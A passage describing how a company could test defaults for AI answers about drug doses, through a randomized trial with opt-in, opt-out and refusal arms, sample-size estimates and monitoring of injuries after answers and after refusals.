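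The randomized comparison is the most important stage, because the earlier ones don't measure what people do. The company would randomly assign users to an unavoidable answer, an opt-out answer, an opt-in answer or a page that withholds the AI answer and shows the drug label and a pharmacist's phone number. Researchers would ask users what they decided to take and check each decision against the label and the facts about that person. Clicks and satisfaction would be secondary measures.

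In the two optional groups, researchers should count everyone assigned, whether or not they changed the setting, because people who change settings may differ from those who don't. The trial should run long enough for people to find the setting. Researchers should also report results separately for older people and those taking many medicines, since a default that helps most people could still harm these groups.

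If 10% of people chose an unsafe dose under one default and 8% under another, a trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be safest to start with invented patients, then move on to real searches about low-risk label facts.

Even a large trial would miss rare disasters, so monitoring has to continue after a company sets its default. The company would need a simple way for patients, pharmacists and poison centres to report injuries and near misses. It should also keep the exact answer or refusal each person saw, so that outside reviewers could judge whether that response contributed to the incident.

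Reviewers would also need to know how many people saw each kind of response. For example, 30 injuries after 10 million answers is a lower rate (3 per million) than 10 injuries after a million refusals (10 per million). Even these rates could mislead, because a good filter refuses the most dangerous questions. It would be fairer to change the default for one class of question in some randomly chosen regions before others, then compare injury rates among everyone who asked that kind of question.
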